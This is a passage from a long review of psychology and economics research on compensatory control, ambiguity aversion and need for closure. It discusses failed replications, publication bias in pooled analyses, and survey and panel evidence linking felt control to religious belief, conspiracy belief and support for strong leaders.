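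Thirteen of the 27 participants chose green after two greens, yellow after two yellows and white after one of each. For any mix that contains both colours, they would have had a better chance of winning if, after one of each, they had bet on whichever colour came first. Suppose the share of green balls is *g*. Green then yellow has probability *g*(1 − *g*), and so does yellow then green, so the two orders are equally likely after a mixed result. Betting on the first colour therefore wins with probability ½*g* + ½(1 − *g*) = ½, while white wins with probability 0.49. The order of the balls picks the colour at random, as a coin toss would in Ellsberg's original bet.

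The classical models of ambiguity aversion, including maxmin expected utility, predict that no one will choose a plan when another does better whatever the mix. Yet 18 of the 27 participants (67 percent) did. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent interval runs from 46 to 83 percent, but even the lower figure is far above zero.

The mistake cost a participant at most 5 cents on average, because a mixed result occurs at most half the time and white is then only one percentage point worse. Many people would miss an advantage so small and hard to see. Kuzmics and colleagues reply that real decisions are seldom simpler than this one. Of the 17 participants who bet on white after both mixed results, 15 also said, when asked, that they would have bet on white without the two preliminary draws. The same way of thinking may therefore produce both choices, in which case the classical models may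 not explain Ellsberg's original result either.

Kuzmics and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jabarian and Lazarus in which people could lose much more by avoiding ambiguity. Participants chose an urn and won if two balls drawn from it had the same colour. The first ball was put back before the second draw. An urn with equal numbers of two colours gives a chance of one half. An unknown mix gives *g*² + (1 − *g*)², where *g* is the share of one colour. This is never less than one half and reaches 58 percent if seven balls in ten share a colour. Even so, 55 percent of participants bet on the known urn. Since not knowing the mix could not hurt them, their choice looks more like a habit than a precaution against the worst case.

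### Whether the same people want closure and avoid ambiguous bets

Psychologists and economists both write about a dislike of ambiguity, but there is only weak evidence that they are measuring the same thing. If the two dislikes do not go together in people, there is little reason to expect an artificial agent that avoids unknown odds to want firm answers as well.

Tanaka, Fujino and colleagues (2015), in *Are ambiguity aversion and ambiguity intolerance identical?*, tested whether people who avoid ambiguous bets also report discomfort with ambiguity. Japanese volunteers made 60 choices between bowls of red and blue chips, some partly hidden, and filled in the need for closure questionnaire. Its subscale for discomfort with ambiguity includes the question about preferring bad news to uncertainty. Among the 26 people whose choices Tanaka and colleagues could analyse, scores on this subscale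 correlated with ambiguity aversion in the bets at *r* = −0.13, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.49 to 0.27. With so few people, the study rules out a strong positive link but not a modest one. None of the other subscales was significantly related to the bets either.

Economists who gave a large sample of university students both choices for money and personality questionnaires also found that the two captured rather different characteristics. Direct questions, such as whether students try to avoid ambiguous situations, were more closely related to ambiguity intolerance. But those questions came from a psychologist's ambiguity scale, so the match may show only that people answer similar questions similarly. *Is it All Connected?* likewise found little relation between personality measures and economic behaviour, although overconfident people were less averse to ambiguity.

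A different questionnaire would probably give similar results. In two American samples, Rautu found that the scales for need for closure, intolerance of ambiguity and intolerance of uncertainty reflected identical or nearly identical general traits. The overlap was smaller in an Italian sample, perhaps because researchers presented the questions in a different format.

Even a strong correlation would not show that losing control makes people avoid ambiguity. To test that, an experimenter would have to lower people's sense of control and then have them choose between Ellsberg's urns. Whitson and Galinsky's stock-market experiment comes close, but its participants may have avoided the less familiar company because they misremembered the news about it as worse than it was.

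## Replications and pooled analyses of the experiments

Most of the early experiments on compensatory control were too small to settle whether their effects are real, so other researchers have repeated some of them with more people. A direct replication uses the original procedure and measures. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different procedure or measure, so defenders of the original finding can attribute a failed replication to the change in method.

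Direct replications are rare in this field. In *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024) list attempts to replicate experiments that lowered people's sense of control by having them recall an event. They classify all of these as conceptual except the test of belief in God by Hoogeveen and colleagues, which was direct. In *Can You Take Back Control?*, Nuding, Williams and Gollwitzer (2025) made another conceptual attempt, testing whether compensatory control can offset distrust in people who are especially sensitive to being victims.

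### Why small experiments report large effects

Kay's original comparison had about nine people in each group, so the observed *d* had to be at least 1.0 to be significant on the usual two-sided test. With 18 people, that test requires a *t* statistic of at least 2.12. For two equal groups, *t* is *d* multiplied by the square root of half the group size, which here gives about 2.12*d*.

Suppose the true effect is 0.38, a figure from a pooled analysis discussed below. Any significant result in the predicted direction would then overstate the effect by a factor of at least 2.6. If 100 teams ran the experiment, about 12 would get a significant result. If journals published only those 12, the published studies would all agree, and their average effect would be above 1.0. The *F* statistic of 5.12 in Kay's study corresponds to a *d* of about 1.07 in a simple comparison of 18 people, just above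 the minimum needed for significance.

Such results also lead later researchers to use samples that are too small. Researchers who expect a *d* of 1.0 need only about 17 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the true effect is 0.38, a sample that size gives them about a one in five chance, and they would need about 110 people per group to reach 80 percent.

Hoogeveen and colleagues pooled the earlier experiments on control threats and belief in a controlling God and found an effect of *d* = 0.60 (95 percent interval 0.25 to 0.96). Only one of those studies, a 2016 conference poster, provided compelling evidence for the effect by itself. Its graph appears to show an average of about 7.8 on a scale that ends at 7. Hoogeveen's team asked for the numbers behind it but got no reply. A 2017 study by Alper and Sümer provided moderate evidence against the effect.

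### The registered test of belief in God

Reviewers approved the hypotheses and planned analyses of Hoogeveen's replication, which Kay co-authored, before data collection began. A Dutch research agency recruited 438 people in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States. Their average ages were 58 and 50, respectively, much older than the usual student samples.

In Kay's recall task, participants wrote about a pleasant event that they had or had not controlled. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how feasible it was that God or some other nonhuman entity at least partly controls events, and how likely it was that events follow such an entity's plan. Afterwards they answered questions about their control over their own lives. The researchers left out Kay's questions about God as a creator, since they matter only if the main effect exists.

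The team expected a larger effect in the United States, where 79 percent of people said in 2016 that they believed in God. In the Netherlands, only 12 percent regularly went to church, and its generous welfare state may reduce people's need for God's help.

| | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a controlling God after recalling control | 2.76 | 3.20 |
| Belief in a controlling God after recalling no control | 2.55 | 3.37 |
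| Bayes factor in favour of no effect on belief | 5.4 | 11.2 |
| Control over the recalled event (control group, no-control group) | 5.62, 2.85 | 5.89, 2.32 |
| Bayes factor in favour of no effect on general sense of control | 8.8 | 4.1 |

The Dutch data were therefore about 5 times more likely, and the American data about 11 times more likely, if the control threat had no effect on belief than if it had one. These Bayes factors adjust for how religious each participant was, so they need not match the raw averages, which differ in the predicted direction only among the Americans. Without that adjustment, the averages for the two countries together imply a *d* of about −0.02, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.16 to 0.12. The interval excludes both the 0.60 from the earlier experiments and the smaller 0.38.

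Insensitive questions probably don't explain the result, because the answers showed expected differences in belief. Religious participants believed far more strongly in a controlling God than nonreligious participants did, and women believed more strongly than men, as in most research on religion. In the United States, the evidence was about 10 to 1 against the threat affecting only religious participants. The Dutch data were inconclusive on this point.

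The control threat also failed to lower participants' general sense of control. Those who recalled an uncontrolled event agreed that they had lacked control over it, but felt no less in control of their lives than the others (*d* = 0.01 in the Netherlands and 0.08 in the United States).

Hoogeveen and colleagues had planned for this possibility by also testing whether people who generally felt less in control believed more strongly in a controlling God, whichever event they had recalled. In the United States they did, with a Kendall's tau correlation of −0.14 and a Bayes factor of 1,185 in favour of the relation. A tau of this size implies that when two Americans differ on both measures, the one who feels less in control is the stronger believer a little under 60 percent of the time. In the Netherlands the correlation was −0.01, with a Bayes factor of about 12 in favour of no relation.

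Compensatory control theory predicts the American correlation, but belief could also affect the sense of control. Someone who thinks that God plans everything has good reason to report little control over their own life. Hoogeveen and colleagues point this out, and suggest that the two processes may reinforce each other. They also suggest that the Dutch may rely on the government or science instead of God, but the experiment did not measure that reliance.

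### Patterns and the paranormal

Whitson and Galinsky's finding that people who lack control see patterns in random material has also replicated poorly. Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, reported seven experiments: three on magical thinking, one on conspiracy beliefs, one on paranormal beliefs and two on the detection of agents that were not there. None provided convincing evidence that a control threat had the predicted effect, and Bayesian analyses favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

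The experiments used several kinds of threat. In most, participants recalled a negative event that they had or had not controlled. In another, they tried to solve unsolvable anagrams before answering questions about belief in foreknowledge. In a third kind, each participant read 64 short descriptions of situations with high or low control. This variety makes it less likely that one badly chosen task explains all the null results. But Van Elk and Lodder did not directly replicate Whitson and Galinsky, who let people choose whether to recall a good or a bad event.

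According to Hoogeveen and colleagues, the threats did not reliably change participants' sense of control. But in four of the seven experiments, people who generally felt less in control were more inclined to see order or hold the beliefs being studied. Van Elk and Lodder had not planned that analysis, but its result is consistent with the American result on beliefs about God. In both cases, people's usual sense of control was related to their beliefs, and an experimental threat made no difference.

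### Six experiments on conspiracy theories

Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, tested the link with belief in conspiracy theories in six online experiments. The table compares the average beliefs of participants who described a lack of control with those of a neutral group, who in most of the experiments described the previous night's dinner. The totals for the first, second and fifth experiments also include a group that described being in control.

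| Participants | What was special about the experiment | Belief after recalling no control | Belief in the neutral group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272 | Whitson and Galinsky's recall task | 3.66 | 3.99 |
| 271 | Participants listed ten uncontrollable situations | 3.96 | 3.77 |
| 195 | No questions about felt control | 3.33 | 3.19 |
| 192 | Questions about 15 specific theories (scale of 1 to 9) | 3.27 | 3.31 |
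| 281 | Theories with and without a controlling group | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 501 | Participants read about a competent government response to a hurricane | 3.98 | 4.15 |
| (same) | Participants read about an incompetent response | 4.16 | 4.08 |

None of the differences was significant. Stojanov and colleagues pooled all the experiments except the one with ten situations, in which the task had not lowered control compared with the neutral group. The pooled *d* was −0.03, with a 95 percent interval from −0.20 to 0.13.

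The first experiment is especially informative because the threat worked. Participants who had recalled a lack of control scored 2.64 on a four-point questionnaire about mastery over their lives, compared with 2.96 in the neutral group, a *d* of about 0.6. Yet their belief in conspiracies was slightly lower than the neutral group's. The figures imply a *d* of −0.27 (interval from about −0.56 to 0.02), which is compatible with at most a very small increase.

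Stojanov and colleagues removed the questions about control from the third experiment, because some psychologists think that answering them can restore a person's sense of control. Belief still did not clearly rise. They also tested whether the threat affects belief only in theories in which someone is in charge. They paired claims that people found about equally believable, such as one that governments control the weather to help certain industries and one that Bigfoot is the result of a failed experiment. The threat had no more effect on belief in claims like the first than in claims like the second.

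The hurricane experiment addressed the substitution problem, that people who have lost control might rely on the government and so not need a conspiracy theory. Stojanov and colleagues described the government's response to a hurricane as either competent or a deadly failure. They expected lack of control to increase belief in conspiracies mainly after the account of failure. The averages differed slightly in that direction, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.26). The experiment did not check whether the recall task lowered participants' sense of control.

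In every experiment, the group that recalled a lack of control was smaller than the neutral group (646 people against 824 in total), which is a weakness of the series. The exclusions that Stojanov and colleagues list for the first five experiments explain only a small part of this gap. Some people probably gave up when they had to write about feeling powerless. If they were the ones most upset by the memory, the experiments lost the people most likely to react.

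Conspiracy theories may also be a poor way to restore order. Stojanov and colleagues point out that the supposed conspirators are usually malevolent, that believers risk ridicule, and that God or the government offers order with fewer drawbacks. Conspiracy theories can even make people feel less in control. In an experiment by Jolley and Douglas, people who had read that vaccines were part of a conspiracy felt more powerless than those who had read arguments against the idea. If this effect is typical, the null results are stronger evidence against applying compensatory control theory to conspiracy beliefs than against the theory as a whole.

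Earlier positive findings might also concern something other than conspiracy theories. For example, Whitson and Galinsky's participants judged whether a burst of emails between colleagues was connected to someone's missed promotion. Van Prooijen and Acker asked people in Amsterdam whether city councillors had taken bribes over a new metro line. Such suspicions are sometimes reasonable, and a person can hold them without believing that a secret group runs the world. Stojanov and colleagues also estimate that the earlier positive studies had only about a 20 percent chance of detecting an effect of the average size in psychology, while two studies that found no effect had chances of 52 and 88 percent.

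Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, pooled 45 effects from 23 published and unpublished studies, including the six above. The average effect was not significant (*d* = −0.05). Effects did not clearly differ by how the experimenters lowered control, whether they checked that they had succeeded, or whether the comparison group had recalled being in control. They also did not clearly differ between students and online workers, which is evidence against the idea that control threats fail only online.

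The predicted effect was more likely to appear when researchers asked about specific conspiracy theories. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* (Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues, 2024) summarises the analysis as showing a small effect on specific theories and none on general measures. The original claim may therefore hold for specific theories, but this is one of several comparisons within the pooled data, and Stojanov's two experiments on specific theories showed no sign of the effect.

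The correlational results again differ from the experimental ones. In Stojanov's first two experiments, people who felt less mastery over their lives believed more in conspiracies (*r* = −0.24 and −0.22), regardless of what they had recalled. Stress, anxiety or low self-esteem might cause both the lower sense of mastery and the stronger belief in conspiracies.

### What the pool of 55 studies shows

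In *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world*, Landau, Kay and Whitson gave the best statistical case for the theory. They pooled 55 studies on whether a loss of control makes people seek structure unrelated to that loss. The average effect was *r* = 0.25, or a *d* of about 0.5, and they found no sign of publication bias.

Van Elk and Lodder repeated this analysis and found strong evidence of publication bias. Hoogeveen and colleagues explain that the original analysis had overestimated the studies' standard errors, possibly because of a coding mistake. To look for missing studies, researchers plot each study's effect against its standard error, which measures how imprecise the estimate is. Large studies should cluster near the true effect, and small ones should scatter widely on both sides of it. If small studies with weak results have stayed unpublished, one side of the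 plot is emptier than the other. Wrong standard errors can hide that gap by misplacing studies on the plot.

With corrected standard errors, the average effect was *r* = 0.26 before adjustment for missing studies and 0.19 (*d* = 0.38) after it. The adjusted effect is still well above zero, and Hoogeveen and colleagues call it small to medium but robust. The adjustment lowers the share of variation that the effect explains from about 7 percent to a little over 3 percent.

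That estimate is probably still too high. The adjustment fills in studies that seem to be missing, but it cannot correct for studies in which researchers tried several measures and reported the one that worked. The large replications also suggest a smaller effect. If the true effect on belief in God were 0.38, an experiment as large as Hoogeveen's would have had at least a 95 percent chance of a significant result in each country, but neither result was significant. A pooled average may also combine real effects on some outcomes, perhaps the preference for stage theories, with no effect on others.

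Researchers rarely see the unpublished studies that make such adjustments necessary. Czepluch and colleagues published theirs as a "file drawer report" so that others would not waste time on the same idea. They had proposed that people who lose control become more alert to their own group's norms, because following those norms lets them act as group members. They had presented this idea at conferences for several years, and other researchers generally agreed that it fitted existing theories.

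In their first study, 117 people on a German campus described two parts of their lives in which they felt helpless, or two in which they felt effective. They then read what most German, Polish or Czech students supposedly thought of 18 kinds of behaviour, such as not tipping in a restaurant, and had to remember these opinions. Those who had written about helplessness remembered 5.41 of the six German opinions on average, and the others remembered 5.43. Scores this close to the maximum left little room for improvement, but the four later studies, which used other designs, also found nothing convincing.

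The five studies of control threats tested a new hypothesis, so their null results were not failed replications. Group-based control theory could be right even if that hypothesis is wrong. The report matters to the pooled evidence because these studies would normally have gone unpublished and been left out of pooled analyses.

### What recalling an event does to people

Defenders of compensatory control reply to the null results mainly by arguing that pleasant memories do not threaten anyone, and that recalling an event is too weak a way to make people feel powerless. Hoogeveen and colleagues discuss both arguments.

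The pleasant events that participants recalled in Hoogeveen's replication were often hardly alarming. One American, asked for an event beyond their control, wrote about a neighbour who had quietly paid for dinner. Seventy participants could not think of a suitable event, but excluding them did not change the conclusion.

*Lacking Control* (2011) supports the idea that the effect of lacking control depends on whether the event is good or bad. In its two experiments, people who lacked control in negative circumstances were more likely to see patterns that were not there, while people who lacked control in positive circumstances saw far fewer images than those with full control. The second result goes beyond what the defenders need to show, because it suggests that uncontrolled good luck can make people less inclined to see order.

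This reply would also undermine Kay's original experiment, which used pleasant memories too. If such memories do not threaten people's sense of control, the experiment's positive result cannot be evidence for compensatory control. Friesen's experiment on windfalls and hierarchy has the same problem. The reply also contradicts the claim that people need order more than control, because that claim implies that windfalls are threatening too. A defender could say that only extraordinary luck is threatening, and Hoogeveen and colleagues note that people tend to credit God with improbable events rather than ordinary luck such as a free dinner.

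Bukowski and colleagues compared the recall tasks directly. They assigned Polish adults to recall an event that they had controlled or one that they had not. Depending on the task, the event could be of any kind, had to be pleasant, or had to be unpleasant. A separate group described walking a familiar route, and the analysis covers 506 people. All three recall tasks produced the expected difference in how much control people said they had had over the event. Recalling any event or an unpleasant one also lowered their sense of control over their lives, but recalling a pleasant one did not, which agrees with the result from Hoogeveen's much larger sample.

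The tasks that lowered control also changed other things. People who freely recalled an uncontrolled event were in a worse mood afterwards than before (*d* = 0.49). They also felt more negative emotions and found the task more tiring than people who recalled a controlled event. The version that asked for unpleasant events was exhausting for everyone, and more people dropped out when asked for one they had fully controlled, so those who finished may differ from those who gave up. The version that asked for pleasant events kept mood constant but did not lower control.

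Part of the problem is that people recall very different things. Bukowski and colleagues also had two judges classify 627 memories that students had written for earlier experiments. In the low-control group, 34 percent of the memories described the writer actively trying to influence events, and 21 percent ended well. A student who writes about losing her passport and then persuading the embassy to help may finish the task feeling more capable. The researchers had already removed the words "any" and "complete" from the instructions because many participants in a previous study had objected that nobody has complete control or no control at all.

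The other main reply, that the task is too weak, has some support. Describing a bad day for a few minutes is very different from living through it, and research on feelings of power suggests that such recall tasks can fail or even backfire when people struggle to find a suitable memory. But Hoogeveen's team found strong evidence that the time people spent on the task did not change its effect on belief. If slow recall is a sign of difficulty, this finding counts against the idea that the task failed because people struggled to find a memory.

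The argument that the tasks were too weak does not explain Stojanov's first experiment, in which the recall task did lower people's sense of control. It also does not explain why small experiments with the same kinds of task found large effects. If a few minutes of writing cannot make people feel powerless, the early results came either from something else, such as mood, or largely from chance and selective publication.

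### Whether a failed manipulation refutes the theory

An experiment tests compensatory control theory only if at least some participants come to feel less in control. By this reasoning, Hoogeveen's replication refutes the claim that Kay's recall task strengthens belief in God but provides little evidence about the effects of a real loss of control.

Kay's team had a reason to expect no difference on the questions about general control, which served as the manipulation check. Participants answered these after the questions about God, so affirming God's control could already have restored their sense of order. In the original research, a separate group had therefore answered the questions about general control, and the task had worked in that group. Hoogeveen and colleagues reply that belief in God did not rise in their experiment, so there is no sign that anyone used it to restore order. Dutch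 participants are an especially good test of this, because at least half of them rated a controlling God at 2 or below on the seven-point scale, and saying that God is probably not in control is unlikely to have comforted them.

The failed check still weakens the theory, because the original experiment was its main causal evidence about belief in God. If the task does not lower people's sense of control, the original result can't count as evidence for the theory either. The remaining evidence is a correlation in one country but not the other. The theory is still plausible and has not been refuted, but it has much weaker support than it seemed to have in 2008.

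The evidence against compensatory control is stronger for conspiracy theories, because belief in them did not rise even when the threat lowered people's sense of control. The theory could still be right if conspiracy theories do not make the world seem orderly, or if people had better substitutes for control. No experiment has yet combined a large sample, a threat that clearly lowers control without lowering mood, and a belief that participants have independently rated as orderly, which together would provide a nearly decisive test.

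### Findings without a large replication

Several of the best designs, including Friesen's work on hierarchy and its experiment on disorderly hierarchies, have no large direct replication on record. Bukowski and colleagues analysed memories from a Leipzig experiment that gave 454 people the same kinds of recall task and then measured their approval of social hierarchies. They studied the memories and do not report whether approval of hierarchy changed. The experiment also compared two recall tasks, so it did not simply repeat Friesen's.

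The same gap exists for the preference for stage theories of disease, grief and moral development, and for the experiment in which people could blame a pill for their tension. Nobody seems to have run a large direct replication of Kay's finding that doubts about outside systems make people overrate their own control. A replication would be especially useful because the finding does not depend on participants recalling a powerless moment.

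Whitson and Galinsky's finding with grainy pictures has been only partly tested. Van Elk and Lodder's results make a large effect on pattern perception unlikely, but they changed the procedures, and no one has yet repeated the original six experiments exactly with several hundred people. Until someone runs these replications, the hierarchy and stage-theory results deserve about as much confidence as the result on God did before 2019.

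## Surveys, panels and real crises

Surveys and disaster studies include people who have really lost a job, a home or a city centre, so the objection that recall tasks are too weak does not apply to them. But these losses are not randomly assigned. People who lose control of their lives usually differ from others in several ways at once, any of which could explain their beliefs.

### Control, government and money around the world

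In the one survey that Kay's team reported alongside its 2008 experiments, lower personal control was associated with more support, across 67 nations, for the view that the government should take responsibility for people's welfare. The link is therefore unlikely to be limited to North American students, but self-interest could also explain it. Someone who is poor, ill or out of work has little control and also stands to gain from a government that provides for everyone, whether or not they need to see the world as orderly.

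In *The Relationship Between Financial Scarcity and Perceived Control Across 51 Societies*, Hilbert, Noordewier and colleagues (2025) asked 12,779 people online whether they had control over their lives and whether they often lacked money or worried about it. People who were short of money tended to feel less in control, but the correlation was weak, averaging −0.18 and ranging from −0.51 in one society to 0.31 in another.

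Being short of money went with a lower sense of control, especially in societies with good institutions. The researchers had predicted that good institutions would instead protect poor people's sense of control, because people who cannot rely on themselves can rely on the state. On average, people one standard deviation shorter of money than their compatriots felt 0.24 standard deviations less in control. This gap was about 0.34 in societies whose institutions were one standard deviation better than average, and about 0.14 where they were one standard deviation worse. The gap was also larger in societies with better welfare provision or labour conditions.

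How much this matters depends on why people want order. If they want it for comfort, a poor Swede may trust the state completely and still feel little personal control, so the survey hardly tests the theory. If they want it as a basis for action, trust in capable institutions should help them feel in control again, and the survey is evidence against that. Hilbert's team also asked people which outside sources of control they relied on. Analyzing those answers would have been a more direct test, but the team dropped that analysis from its plan before testing the predictions about institutions.

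Comparison with neighbours could also explain the pattern. A person who is short of money has less than most people nearby in a rich country, but in a poor country many neighbours are short of money too. In exploratory analyses, the link between money and control was weaker in poorer, more traditional and more collectivist societies, and in those with stricter norms. Such societies also tend to have weaker institutions, so it is hard to tell which of these features matters.

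### Unemployment and the wish for a strong leader

Kakkar and Sivanathan (2017), in *When the appeal of a dominant leader trumps a prestige leader*, proposed that a bad economy makes people feel less in control, and that they look to a dominant leader to make up for it. Shortly before the last presidential debate of 2016, the researchers asked 750 Americans whether they would vote for Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton or neither. They matched each person's zip code with local figures on unemployment, poverty and empty housing. People in worse-off areas were more likely to prefer Trump to Clinton, even after the researchers adjusted for income and political leaning.

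But local hardship predicted a preference for neither candidate (a coefficient of 4.27) almost as strongly as it predicted a preference for Trump (4.51), both compared with a preference for Clinton. Hardship may therefore have turned people against the governing party's candidate rather than towards a dominant leader. The effect was also small. Adding local hardship to the model raised the explained variation in voting intention from 22.2 to 22.7 percent.

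Kakkar and Sivanathan then asked 1,403 Americans what qualities they wanted in a leader of their own town or city. People in worse-off areas wanted more dominance (*p* = 0.035) and less prestige (*p* = 0.016). These answers do not depend on anyone's opinion of Trump or Clinton, so they are better evidence of a link between hardship and a preference for dominant leaders. Neither American survey measured felt control, so neither shows that it plays a role in this link.

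The researchers used the World Values Survey, which asks people in about 100 countries the same questions every few years. They had usable answers from 138,323 people in 69 countries, going back to 1994. Participants had rated their control over their lives from 1 to 10 and, on a four-point scale, the idea of a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections. Where unemployment had risen, people felt less in control and were more favourable to such a leader.

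The effects were tiny. A one-unit rise in unemployment, presumably one percentage point, was associated with a rise of 0.01 points in support for a strong leader on a four-point scale. A reduced sense of control accounted for 0.0002 points of that rise (95 percent interval 0.0001 to 0.0004), or about 2 percent. With so many answers, even an effect this small is statistically significant. If unemployment rose by ten percentage points, support would rise by about 0.1 points, of which a reduced sense of control would account for about 0.002.

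Kakkar and Sivanathan also expected the path through felt control to be stronger among people proud of their nationality, as theories about groups predict. They estimated it at 0.0007 for prouder people and 0.0003 for less proud people. Both figures are higher than the 0.0002 for everyone, although an average should lie between the two, so the estimate seems to depend on the model's setup.

### Why mediation does not establish cause

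The figure of 0.0002 comes from a mediation analysis, which divides an association into a part that passes through a third variable and a part that does not. The researcher estimates how much felt control falls when unemployment rises, then how much support for a strong leader rises when felt control falls and unemployment stays the same. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect.

The result can be interpreted causally only if nothing else connects felt control with support for a strong leader. Suppose unemployment convinces people that their politicians are corrupt. Their disgust might make them both feel powerless and want a leader who ignores parliament. The multiplication would then give a positive indirect effect, even if restoring people's sense of control would not change their view of strong leaders.

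The order of events is also uncertain. Participants answered both questions in the same interview, and admiring strong leaders may lead someone to think that ordinary people control very little. Even randomly assigning unemployment would not solve this problem, because people's felt control would still depend on their personality and circumstances. Kakkar and Sivanathan ran a supplementary experiment that manipulated felt control, which is a better way to test whether it affects support for strong leaders.

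The large sample is weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone interviewed in the same country in the same year has the same unemployment figure. The comparison is therefore between countries and years, and there are far fewer of those than 138,323. A country with rising unemployment may also be going through a corruption scandal or a wave of crime.

Questions about people's own hardship avoid part of this problem. In the World Values Survey's round of 2010 to 2016, 52,325 people in 54 countries answered such questions. Those who had gone without food or medicine, or who worried about losing their job, were more favourable to a strong leader and, to about the same degree, to letting experts rather than the government make decisions. Once hardship is taken into account, felt control no longer reliably predicts either preference. Hardship may therefore make people want a change of government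 in general, for reasons unrelated to their sense of control.

### Dominant leaders and populist leaders

In Scientific American's *Explaining the Global Rise of “Dominance” Leadership*, Kakkar and Sivanathan apply their findings to Trump, Viktor Orbán, Rodrigo Duterte, Nicolás Maduro and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whom they call populist authoritarian leaders. But dominance is a way of gaining rank and populism is a view of politics, so a leader may show either without the other. A general who seizes power, for example, may be dominant but not populist.

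The distinction matters more in elections, because voters freely give power to the candidate they prefer. Kakkar and Sivanathan found that a separate sample of 120 people rated Trump higher than Clinton on dominance (5.51 versus 4.71 out of 7) and lower on prestige (3.54 versus 4.68). More liberal participants tended to rate Trump as more dominant (*r* = 0.57) and Clinton as less dominant (*r* = −0.45). They also tended to rate Trump lower and Clinton higher on prestige. Many of Trump's supporters may therefore have chosen him because they admired him, in which case their votes are not evidence that they wanted a dominant leader.

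The World Values Survey question has a different weakness. It describes a leader who does not have to bother with elections, which means a dictator, but many populists want more votes on more subjects. The welder's vote for a candidate who promises order could reflect a wish for dominance, for a voice against the elite or for an end to elections. These surveys do not measure all three in the same people.

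### Following the same people

Researchers can track how a person changes by surveying the same people repeatedly, in what is known as a panel. Suppose the welder usually rates his control over his life at 5 out of 7, but at 3 in the year his factory closes. With panel data, a researcher can test whether he believes in more conspiracies after his rating falls than he normally does, which is a different question from whether people who usually answer 3 believe in more conspiracies than people who usually answer 5.

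Compensatory control theory is about the second kind of change, but most of the survey evidence is about the first. Tracking the same people over time rules out lasting differences between them, such as upbringing, education and temperament, as explanations, because the welder's childhood is the same at every interview. It does not rule out other changes in the same year. For example, losing his job may also have given him more time to spend online.

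Albath and colleagues used both comparisons in a panel of 55,269 New Zealanders between 2019 and 2022. Each year, participants rated the statement that official accounts of major world events often hide the truth. In three of the years, they also rated whether they lacked control over important parts of their lives and whether others had too much. The statistical model separates each person's usual level from how far they departed from it each year.

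People who usually felt less in control also usually believed more in conspiracies, as in earlier surveys. The effect within individuals was much smaller. When someone's sense of control was one point below its usual level, their belief a year later was about 0.05 points higher than usual on a seven-point scale. The standardised effect was −0.04, and the benchmarks that Albath and colleagues use for effects over time are 0.03 for small and 0.07 for medium.

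This is some of the best evidence that losing control comes before a rise in conspiracy belief, but the belief does not seem to have compensated by restoring a sense of control. People whose belief rose felt slightly less in control a year later (a standardised effect of −0.05). They might still have felt better for a week after adopting the belief, which yearly interviews would miss.

The results for the other needs in the study also fit poorly with the idea that people use conspiracy theories to make up for whatever they lack. A weaker sense of belonging was followed by slightly more belief, but so was a stronger sense of meaning in life. Changes in self-esteem did not predict belief. All of these effects were smaller than the one for control.

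The timing of the interviews suggests another explanation. Most took place during the pandemic, when restrictions limited people's choices and gave some a reason to distrust officials. A vaccine mandate, for example, might have led someone who objected to it to report both less control and more suspicion. The survey's wording makes this more likely, since complaining that other people have too much power over one's life is already close to being suspicious of the authorities.

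The panel's small effect need not conflict with the pooled analysis by Stojanov and Halberstadt, which found no overall sign that people use conspiracy beliefs to make up for lost control. Rigg (2021) reports in *Study suggests conspiracy theory beliefs are not used to compensate* that 78 percent of the studies in that analysis used a recall task. Those studies measured effects minutes after people remembered a loss of control, whereas Albath and colleagues measured them a year after people reported one. The panel therefore gives some support to the view that the recall tasks were too weak, though its own effect was also small.

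### Threat, need for closure and ideology

Jost and colleagues have argued that people adopt the ideology that best suits their psychological needs. In Kakkar and Sivanathan's summary, people who want order and closure, or who feel threatened, are drawn to conservatism and right-wing authoritarianism. If this were generally true, a frightened or uncertain population should move to the right on most issues.

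In *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat, the Political Domain, and the Country* (2021), Mark Brandt and colleagues tested how six kinds of threat relate to political views, using World Values Survey answers from 60,378 people in 56 countries and territories. People who felt economically threatened tended to hold more left-wing views on economic issues, while people who felt threatened by violence tended to hold more right-wing views on cultural issues. Both patterns had exceptions, and the associations varied between countries in ways that the countries' characteristics mostly did not explain.

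This fits compensatory control theory better than it fits a simple shift to the right. A welfare state and a strict moral code both make life more predictable, though they belong to opposite sides of politics in many countries. Kay's 67-nation survey also linked low control to support for government provision, usually a left-wing position. But practical interests would produce much the same pattern, since people who fear unemployment have reason to want benefits and people who fear crime have reason to want more police.

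Researchers studying the need for closure have reached a similar conclusion. In *Revisiting the Rigidity-of-the-Right Hypothesis* (2023), Thomas Costello and colleagues pooled 708 effects from studies with 187,612 participants. They combined the need for closure with related traits such as dogmatism and intolerance of ambiguity. More rigid people were consistently more conservative on social issues. On economic issues the link was small and inconsistent, and outside the United States it was not statistically significant.

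Costello and colleagues also found that earlier research had exaggerated the link between rigidity and conservatism by relying on unrepresentative samples and on Americans. Some questionnaires inflated the link further by including political content in their measures of rigidity, so a conservative could score as rigid merely by expressing a conservative opinion. People who want firm answers can find them in both left-wing and right-wing party programmes, and which they choose probably depends partly on the answers on offer in their country.

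### A Malaysian election

Kay and colleagues also looked for compensatory control in a real political event. According to Scientific American's *In God We Trust*, they questioned Malaysian university students two weeks before the 2008 general election and again two weeks after it. The students' faith in a controlling God was stronger while the government's future was in doubt, as the hydraulic idea predicts.

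The short interval makes slow changes, such as a national religious revival, an unlikely explanation. But an election changes more than the stability of the government. Campaigns bring religion into public debate, and some students may have been praying for a particular result. The election also may not have settled anything. The ruling coalition lost the two-thirds majority in parliament it had held for decades, so a student could reasonably have found politics less predictable afterwards.

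### Religion after the Christchurch earthquake

An earthquake is harder to confuse with politics. Kakkar and Sivanathan doubt that earthquakes make people want dominant leaders, because they think only threats that people could foresee or manage with enough effort have that effect. But compensatory control theory suggests that people in a region hit by an earthquake should have more need of a God who is in charge, because the earthquake shows so plainly that large events can happen without warning.

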